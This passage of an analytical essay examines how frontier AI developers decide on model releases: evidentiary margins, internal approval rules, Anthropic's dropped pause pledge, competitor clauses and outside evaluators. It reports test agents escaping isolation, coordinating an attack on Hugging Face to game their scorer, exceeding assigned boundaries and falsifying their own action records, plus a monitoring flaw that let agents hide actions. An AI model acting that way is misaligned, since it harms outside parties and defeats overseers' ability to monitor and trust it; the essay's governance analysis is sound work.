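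The right margin depends on how wrong such estimates tend to be. One alternative is to require a 95% chance that the act does more good than harm. Suppose errors in the estimated ratio of benefits to harms follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The developer then needs a margin of about 3 if the typical error is a factor of two, about 6 if it is a factor of three, and about 10 if it is a factor of four. Saunders's figure is therefore reasonable for a new kind of model whose effects nobody can estimate well, but probably too strict for a small update to a familiar one. A developer that wants a smaller margin should show that its past estimates were accurate, and should add something to the margin for bias in its own favour.

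### Whether holding back needs the same proof

If a developer needed overwhelming evidence before it could delay a release, it would have to launch every model whose danger was only probable. Saunders fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, and thinks this is the right attitude when a failure would be unrecoverable. A delay also gives the developer time to gather the evidence it lacks. Worse results on two kinds of test were enough reason for OpenAI not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, even without proof that it would harm anyone, because customers could keep using the previous model.

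The first argument for equal proof is that delay also harms people who didn't consent to it, such as security teams without the model and patients whose treatments it would have helped develop. Excessive caution is also hard to expose, because nobody sees what a withheld model would have done. A company could cite dangers for years without learning that it was wrong.

These losses count against holding back. In the formula, they increase D, the loss from delay, so a developer should tolerate a higher chance of a flaw before withholding a model. For most delays D is small, and a well-founded suspicion is still enough to justify waiting. But D may be larger than H if the withheld model is the only quick way to fix a flaw that attackers are exploiting, and the developer then needs strong evidence to justify withholding it.

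The evidence a developer needs also depends on how long it wants to delay. Suppose a flawed release would do 50 units of harm, each week of delay does 1 unit, and a warning sign puts the chance of a flaw at 10%. If further tests are certain to find any flaw, they prevent 5 units of harm on average, which justifies waiting up to five weeks. If the tests have only a 50% chance of finding it, they justify up to two and a half weeks. To justify a six-month delay, the developer would need stronger reason to suspect a flaw, a flaw that would do more harm, or a delay that does less harm per week.

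In September 2026, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back new top-level models until the end of the year, ending the delay early if OpenAI released an upgrade or another company plausibly caught up. He thought Anthropic was clearly ahead at the time, so he expected it to lose little by waiting. Anthropic could therefore have accepted the suggestion on fairly weak evidence of danger.

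## Who decides inside the company, and what binds them

Mowshowitz could only make a suggestion, and someone inside Anthropic had to decide whether to follow it. The company's rules determined who made that decision, whom they had to consult and whether they had to give reasons. Those rules matter because the people who set a strict standard may be the same people who want to launch a few months later.

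### What a defensible procedure needs

In the coding-agent example, one reviewer's objection delayed a launch. Objections can work this way only if the company has decided in advance who hears them and what happens when nobody can answer them.

A named person should make the decision, so that someone has to answer for it later. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and about the resulting training or release plans. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that the company has broken it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, although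 the September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning let any senior reviewer veto a run. Holden Karnofsky observed in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that Google DeepMind's original framework left the company to choose safeguards case by case.

The person who reviews the decision shouldn't gain from the release. At Anthropic, in-house specialists assess the risks and other staff look for weaknesses in their report. Outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, but Anthropic is required to use them only if a report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. (The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.) Claude also reviews the risk assessment in a section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). It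 may catch mistakes, but it isn't a disinterested reviewer of a report on itself.

The decision-maker should receive objections in writing and answer them the same way. Anthropic sends staff comments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the report, and later to the board and the trust, but nobody has to reply to the comments. OpenAI's guidelines are stricter for the training runs they cover, because the training team must respond to a colleague's dissent report.

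The board should hear about a serious disagreement before the launch. Anthropic's executives normally inform the board and the trust after approving a risk report, when the model may already be in use. Both bodies must also approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks. This is a good rule, because executives have strong reasons to find that argument convincing. But the executives also approve the report containing the argument, so they have a large say in whether it counts as a major reason. It would be safer to let any reviewer send an unanswered objection to the board.

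Staff need a protected way to report that the company is breaking its rules. Anthropic's employees can do this anonymously and can choose to send their complaint to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must also receive it, but the policy doesn't require this for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. The board receives quarterly updates and hears sooner only about substantiated reports of a material safety risk, so other reports could reach it too late when they concern an imminent launch.

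A dated record lets others judge the decision by what the company knew at the time. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must discuss whether certain internal deployments since the last report still look reasonable. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its judgements were sound. These reviews can reveal small lapses. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of others.

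### If-then commitments

A decision-maker can follow a good procedure and still decide badly. An if-then commitment limits the decision-maker's options in advance. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or training until they are.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in his primer. Suppose a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer the model to users only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may keep the model at all only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

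The ideal test would be to give untrained people the model and see whether they could build a weapon with its help. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions probably can't advise someone on building the weapon. Doing well on them proves much less, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when the model is close to having the capability.

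He hoped such commitments would appeal both to people who expected dangerous models soon and to people who didn't, since the second group would be promising little more than tests. Safety teams would know what they had to build and by when. Companies would compete to develop good safeguards, and regulators could later adopt the rules that had worked. By the time he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind and sixteen companies had announced that they would. The early frameworks differed in how firmly they bound the company. OpenAI's allowed the release only of models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which gave it an alternative to stopping.

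Someone also has to decide what a company's safety commitments mean. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three disputes tracked by the Midas Project, a group that monitors companies' safety policies.

| Developer | Rule | What happened | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No release if a model lies more than half the time on an honesty test | A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The rule didn't apply to a coding model |
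| OpenAI | A "High" rating for cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment | It released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that, it acknowledged, might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone over long periods |
| Google | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | An updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | The older model's evaluations applied; it later said it had run more |

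Each explanation might be defensible, but in each case the company that wanted the release also judged whether its own rule allowed it.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Gallagher considers Anthropic's policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

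Anthropic had already made the rules around this pledge more flexible. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the pledge itself on 24 February 2026.

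The company's main reason is that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

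Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. Crossing a threshold could force a ruinous halt, so the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But two weeks before the change, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and that it was relying on more subjective judgement than it liked.

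The first reason is the counterfactual argument applied to a rule instead of a model, and it depends on the same evidence about what rivals would do. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the pledge and added an exception for that situation, with a test for when the exception applied. Karnofsky's reason is harder to rebut. A company is more likely to admit to a dangerous capability if doing so doesn't force it to shut down its research, but the admission then also commits the company to less.

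One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that if the pledge had always depended on other companies making similar ones, the company could have said so in the policy from the start. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

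Anthropic replaced the pledge with risk reports, a set of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and commitments that depend on what competitors do. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets it will grade itself against, not "hard commitments". It has still acted on at least one of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards and judged the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The policy also lets Anthropic pause when no rule requires it to, as it did that autumn by delaying a training run.

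That freedom doesn't help an employee who thinks the company should have paused and didn't. Under the old policy, training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards was a breach that staff could report. The new policy may leave that decision to the company's judgement, in which case staff could disagree with it but not report it as a breach.

### What competitor clauses require

Three of Anthropic's commitments depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to models past its threshold for automated AI research. The third, a promise to match a competitor's better safeguard, is not limited to those models. OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, allows the company to relax a safeguard in response to what competitors do.

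| Clause | When it applies | What the developer must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead | It has or will soon have a model past that threshold, with "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors at that level can make such an argument | "meet or exceed" their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
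| Anthropic, a better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | "make a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| OpenAI, careless rival | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and acknowledging the adjustment publicly |

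Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of two rivals, one careful and one careless. It can't show that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, so the first clause doesn't apply. The second doesn't apply either, because the careless rival can't argue that its risk is contained. Neither clause therefore requires a delay, even though a developer is most tempted to cut corners in a close race with at least one careless company.

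A clause that depends on rivals can be reasonable. Askell and colleagues' model implies that companies are more willing to be careful when they expect others to be, and a promise to match a careful rival gives that rival a reason to stay careful. The problem with Anthropic's clause is that the duty to delay begins only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it is free to proceed when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's clause at least puts the burden on the company that wants to relax a safeguard. A better clause for Anthropic would keep the duty to delay in force unless the company could show that a named rival had a comparable model and weaker safeguards.

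### A threshold met before its consequences were settled

In November 2026 Anthropic had to apply the new policy to its most important threshold. The threshold is met if AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and further acceleration is likely.

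According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had said that the model didn't meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's overall rate of progress.

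The case had been close for months. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders can't check the November decision in the same way because Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind it.

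The policy sets out plans for this stage, including logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats. But Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and an if-then commitment is supposed to settle those implications before the condition is met. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as security able to resist well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them alone.

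### Changing the rules

Developers will sometimes need to change their rules, because frontier AI is new and a threshold that seemed clear in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company records the differences and publishes the new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

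Some revisions to Anthropic's policy tightened the rules. Version 3.2 let the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose redactions, but it also narrowed the threshold for automated research. AI that greatly sped up research would no longer count if overall progress were constant or slowing. That version took effect on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and nothing suggests that it changed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold. But it did not publish its assessment under both definitions, which would have shown whether the change affected the result.

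A developer should give notice, perhaps 30 days, before it loosens a rule, and publish its reasons and how the change would affect models it is already building. Someone outside the company should review the change and publish an opinion before the new rule takes effect. Any decision already under way should stay under the old rule. Tighter rules can apply at once, since outsiders lose little if those rules turn out to be too strict.

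The ban on changes during a pending decision is the most important of these. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering an update to its policy while assessing whether it had met the threshold. The update was meant to preserve human control over the development of new models, so it may well have been an improvement. But a company that can rewrite a rule while applying it isn't really bound by the rule, even if it does so well. If the old rule would cause obvious harm, the board could grant and publish a one-off exception, which would keep the rule in force for the next decision.

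### Money and the stock market

The people who apply these rules usually own part of the company. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This arrangement could protect a cautious decision from outside shareholders who want a launch, but it gives less protection if the founders and employees want one themselves.

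The sums involved make delay expensive. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and named computing contracts worth roughly $637 billion. Mowshowitz adds that the company presents automating its own research as necessary to keep up with rivals. An executive who has told investors this will find it awkward to halt that research, even if the company is sincere about its safety policy.

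A listing can also make a company more candid, because misleading investors carries legal risk. Zinner found that Anthropic warned in its first filing that it might not notice an acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later, the company added that this had already happened. But a hospital that a model might harm needs different information from a shareholder, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else.

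Developers can limit these conflicts but not eliminate them. They should disclose the financial interests of everyone who approves or reviews a major release, and stop those people from trading shares while the decision is pending. A safety reviewer's bonus shouldn't depend on the launch date. At least one person with the power to send an objection to the board should own no shares.

### Disclosing internal deployment

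Outsiders see so little of internal deployment that the company's account is often the only evidence that it followed its own procedure there. Charnock and colleagues propose what that account should contain.

| Category | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and the share of internal computing they use |
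| Usage | Which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors and restricts them, whether it has tried to make them fool their monitors, and how they score on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Which uses it forbids, roughly how many employees have access, which behaviour it watches for and how it would respond |

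Publishing some of this could do harm. A rival might speed up its own internal research if it learned that a developer had shifted a large amount of computing power to such work, and details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Developers already disclose some comparable figures. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average.

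Anthropic's policy covers part of this list. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days run from that determination rather than from the first day of use, so a slow assessment delays disclosure. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Developers should also disclose who approved internal use and when it began. Anthropic disclosed the start date for Mythos Preview.

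## Letting outsiders check the decision

Anthropic could have left out the date when it began using Mythos Preview internally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that this is a general problem. He says the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outsiders can find omissions only if the company lets them see enough.

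### Five levels of scrutiny

| Level | Access needed | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a published report | The report, ideally with nothing blacked out | Weak reasoning and unsupported claims | Facts the company left out |
| Testing a model through an interface | The version that will go on sale, and enough time | Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour that customers could meet | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
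| Testing with safeguards off | A special version, preferably with its unedited reasoning | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | How the company itself uses the model |
| Auditing the company's practices | Code, records and staff | Faulty monitoring, and rules that staff don't follow | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Working inside the company | Continuing access to systems and people | Problems that arise between reports, and decisions before they are final | Whatever is off limits, or more than the team has time to read |

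Outside reviewers can find a bad argument in a report even when they can't tell what facts are missing. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey about model use, but METR thought it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Reviewers can check more when they have the full text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the redactions mattered.

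Testing through an interface shows how the model behaves, but testers find less when they are rushed. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with Astra before its public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The tests also have to suit the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which reveals little about an agent that works alone for hours.

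Safeguards can hide an ability that an attacker might later unlock, so evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such tests also carry risk. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents of models exceeding the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Before asking for an unprotected model, an evaluator should show that it can contain one.

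An audit covers the systems around the model. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its internal agents. The researchers saw code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Someone who could only prompt the model would probably have missed this flaw, because it was in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

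### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

During the same weeks, two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice after they asked how it had put the data together and pointed out gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists their main sources as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning.

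The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway.

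This gave the public an account of the agents' motives from people who didn't work for OpenAI. The return visits also made the account more accurate. The reviewers had thought a word in the messages meant a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one heavily involved in organising the others.

They also found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. This is a problem for every outside reviewer, because transcripts are among the best evidence available. There was also so much material that the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

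OpenAI decided which dates the reviewers could examine. Earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies were all out of scope. The reviewers could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have run the experiment or whether its fixes were adequate. METR had proposed a broader investigation in July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

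### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei said they could check a company's claims about its practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

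Amodei also wanted the evaluators to be permanent. Evaluators who stay can see more than what a company has prepared for a two-week visit. They can notice, for example, that a test has been postponed twice or that nobody answered an alert. He hoped their presence would also make it easier for companies to agree on common standards, since each could have some confidence that the others were keeping to them.

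### What the evaluators had received by December

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Staff may otherwise share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

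At the time, METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage and more limited, so by mid-October Accenture still didn't have the access Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms.

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
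- METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In early December Mowshowitz wrote that the developers weren't providing the full employee-like access they had promised. OpenAI's announcement supports this. OpenAI is offering evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, and acknowledges that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The engagements are also temporary. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

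Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already made a public commitment. The researchers' complaint matches the published terms, though as former employees they may have a grievance against the company.

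The criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which by its own account gave one evaluator most of what Amodei had promised. METR didn't immediately comment on that account when Reuters asked, and the exclusion of model architecture is a real gap. But the two companies differ enough that it's misleading to say neither kept its word.

### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The last of these varied most in 2026.

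| Review | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | Model through an interface | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Broad summary only; the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions |
| METR on the Hugging Face agents | Transcripts, messages and staff | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; METR could say whether important information was missing |
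| SecureBio on Anthropic's August risk report | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
| METR inside Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

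An evaluator has considerable protection if it may say "we were not allowed to publish this, and it matters", even if the company controls the details. If it can't mention the redactions, it has almost none, because readers will take the published summary for the whole finding. Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

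The developer still chooses its evaluators and may also pay them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that test, Accenture shouldn't have been Anthropic's first choice, even if its staff do excellent work.

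METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. It accepts free use of models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits during the Hugging Face investigation. METR has disclosed that its dependence on access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. In the Hugging Face report, it says it worried that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. These disclosures make METR easier to trust, but they also show that an evaluator can depend on a developer's goodwill even when it refuses the developer's money.

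Personal ties are hard to avoid as well. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and evaluated AI for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. Banning all such ties would leave few competent reviewers, so it is more practical to require reviewers to disclose them and to exclude anyone with a financial interest in the result.

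A reviewer's independence is tested most after an adverse finding. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report and then received employee-level access, and METR's *Updates* lists two later reviews of the August report. Anthropic evidently didn't punish the criticism, but a developer could punish a reviewer by letting a short contract expire. Longer appointments would help, as would a promise to publish the reasons for ending one early.

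### Evaluator shopping

A developer that can choose its evaluator may choose the one that is least demanding and most lenient. This practice, called evaluator shopping, can do harm even when every evaluator is honest.

Suppose five evaluators examine a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly approving it. A developer that has to accept whichever evaluator it is assigned gets a mistaken approval 16% of the time, but one that can consult all five and publish only the most favourable opinion gets one 58% of the time. This is the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, with the most lenient evaluator in place of the most optimistic developer. A developer that has worked with all five before may not need to consult them all, because it can guess which will be easiest to satisfy.

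Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed that government agencies rate evaluators on predefined criteria, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The framework also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and making their staff wait before taking jobs with developers. Together, these measures would give evaluators little to gain from being lenient.

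Random assignment works only if there are enough good evaluators. The head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and few of those could evaluate every kind of risk. Ratings could also mislead, because an agency can judge whether a review is well argued but may never learn whether its conclusion was right. Evaluators might therefore learn to write impressive reports instead of finding faults. The proposal would still be better than letting developers choose their evaluators. Until a government adopts it, a developer could name its evaluators before testing begins and publish every opinion it receives.

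### Weak science, exposed secrets and false comfort

The science of AI evaluation is immature, so even a fully independent evaluator's tests can mislead in the same ways as a developer's own. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood thinks the findings can still be very meaningful, and cites fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. This problem affects audits much less, because checking whether staff answered an alert or whether a safeguard was switched on doesn't require a theory of how models generalise.

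Developers worry more about secrets. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, fearing that findings might reveal trade secrets. Evaluators who work with several companies could also carry ideas from one to another. METR's account of how it protects confidential information (2026) addresses part of this worry. Its staff can use only approved software on its computers, and can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. METR has also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes neither exposed sensitive information.

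These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and evaluators need to know some secrets. Details of how a company trained a model, for example, may be valuable to a rival and also explain why the model misbehaves. It makes sense to let evaluators see such details but restrict what they publish. If a developer withholds them entirely, it should say so, and nobody should treat the review as covering risks that depend on those details.

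The most serious danger of outside review is false reassurance. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of established procedure.

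A small team of evaluators can catch repeated violations by checking a random sample of decisions. Suppose they review 5% of a company's safety decisions. If staff break a rule 20 times, the evaluators have a 64% chance of seeing at least one breach, but only a 5% chance if staff break it once. The release of a dangerous model might be a single decision, so evaluators should examine every major release and sample only the routine work.

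### What scrutiny can do without blocking power

None of these evaluators can stop a release, so their effect depends on whether the developer listens. Let p be the chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, d the chance that evaluators find it, and h the chance that the developer acts on what they find. The risk that remains is:

p × (1 − d × h)

| Situation | Chance of a flaw (p) | Chance of finding it (d) | Chance of acting on it (h) | Remaining risk |
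|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside evaluators | 10% | 0% | – | 10% |
| Evaluators with limited access | 10% | 60% | 50% | 7% |
| Evaluators with better access | 10% | 90% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Limited access, but the developer always acts | 10% | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Limited access, and the developer does less testing of its own | 15% | 60% | 50% | 10.5% |

In this example, getting the developer to act on every finding reduces the risk more than improving access does. The last row shows false reassurance, where the developer takes less care because someone else is checking, leaving the public slightly worse off than with no evaluators.

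If outside evaluators confirm that a safeguard exists and works as described, a rival deciding whether to match it doesn't have to take the company's word for it. Outside scrutiny can also catch some problems that a developer misses, as it did when researchers found the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. And executives have a reason to be careful if evaluators can publish what they find.

Outside review can't replace consent. If a model puts a hospital at risk, the hospital hasn't agreed to that risk just because METR has read the transcripts. Evaluators also can't settle how much risk is acceptable. They might estimate a 2% chance of a serious attack, and the developer could accept their whole report and still release the model.

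A developer can narrow this gap by promising not to release a model until it has answered its evaluators' objections in writing and let them publish the exchange. It could go further and agree to wait whenever the evaluators conclude that the evidence doesn't meet the standard it set before testing. Either promise would give outsiders more influence than they had in 2026, but the developer could withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

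## When a joint body or a regulator should decide

For most decisions, a promise that the developer can later withdraw is enough. A company can decide on its own when to update a familiar model or which customers may try it first, because others can usually limit the damage if it chooses badly. But there are a few decisions a developer shouldn't make alone, even if its evidence is good and its motives are sincere.

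### Decisions that should leave the developer's hands

A release that could do irreversible harm to outsiders should first need approval from a joint body or a regulator that answers to the people at risk. If a company publishes the weights of a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon, fining the company later can't undo the harm.

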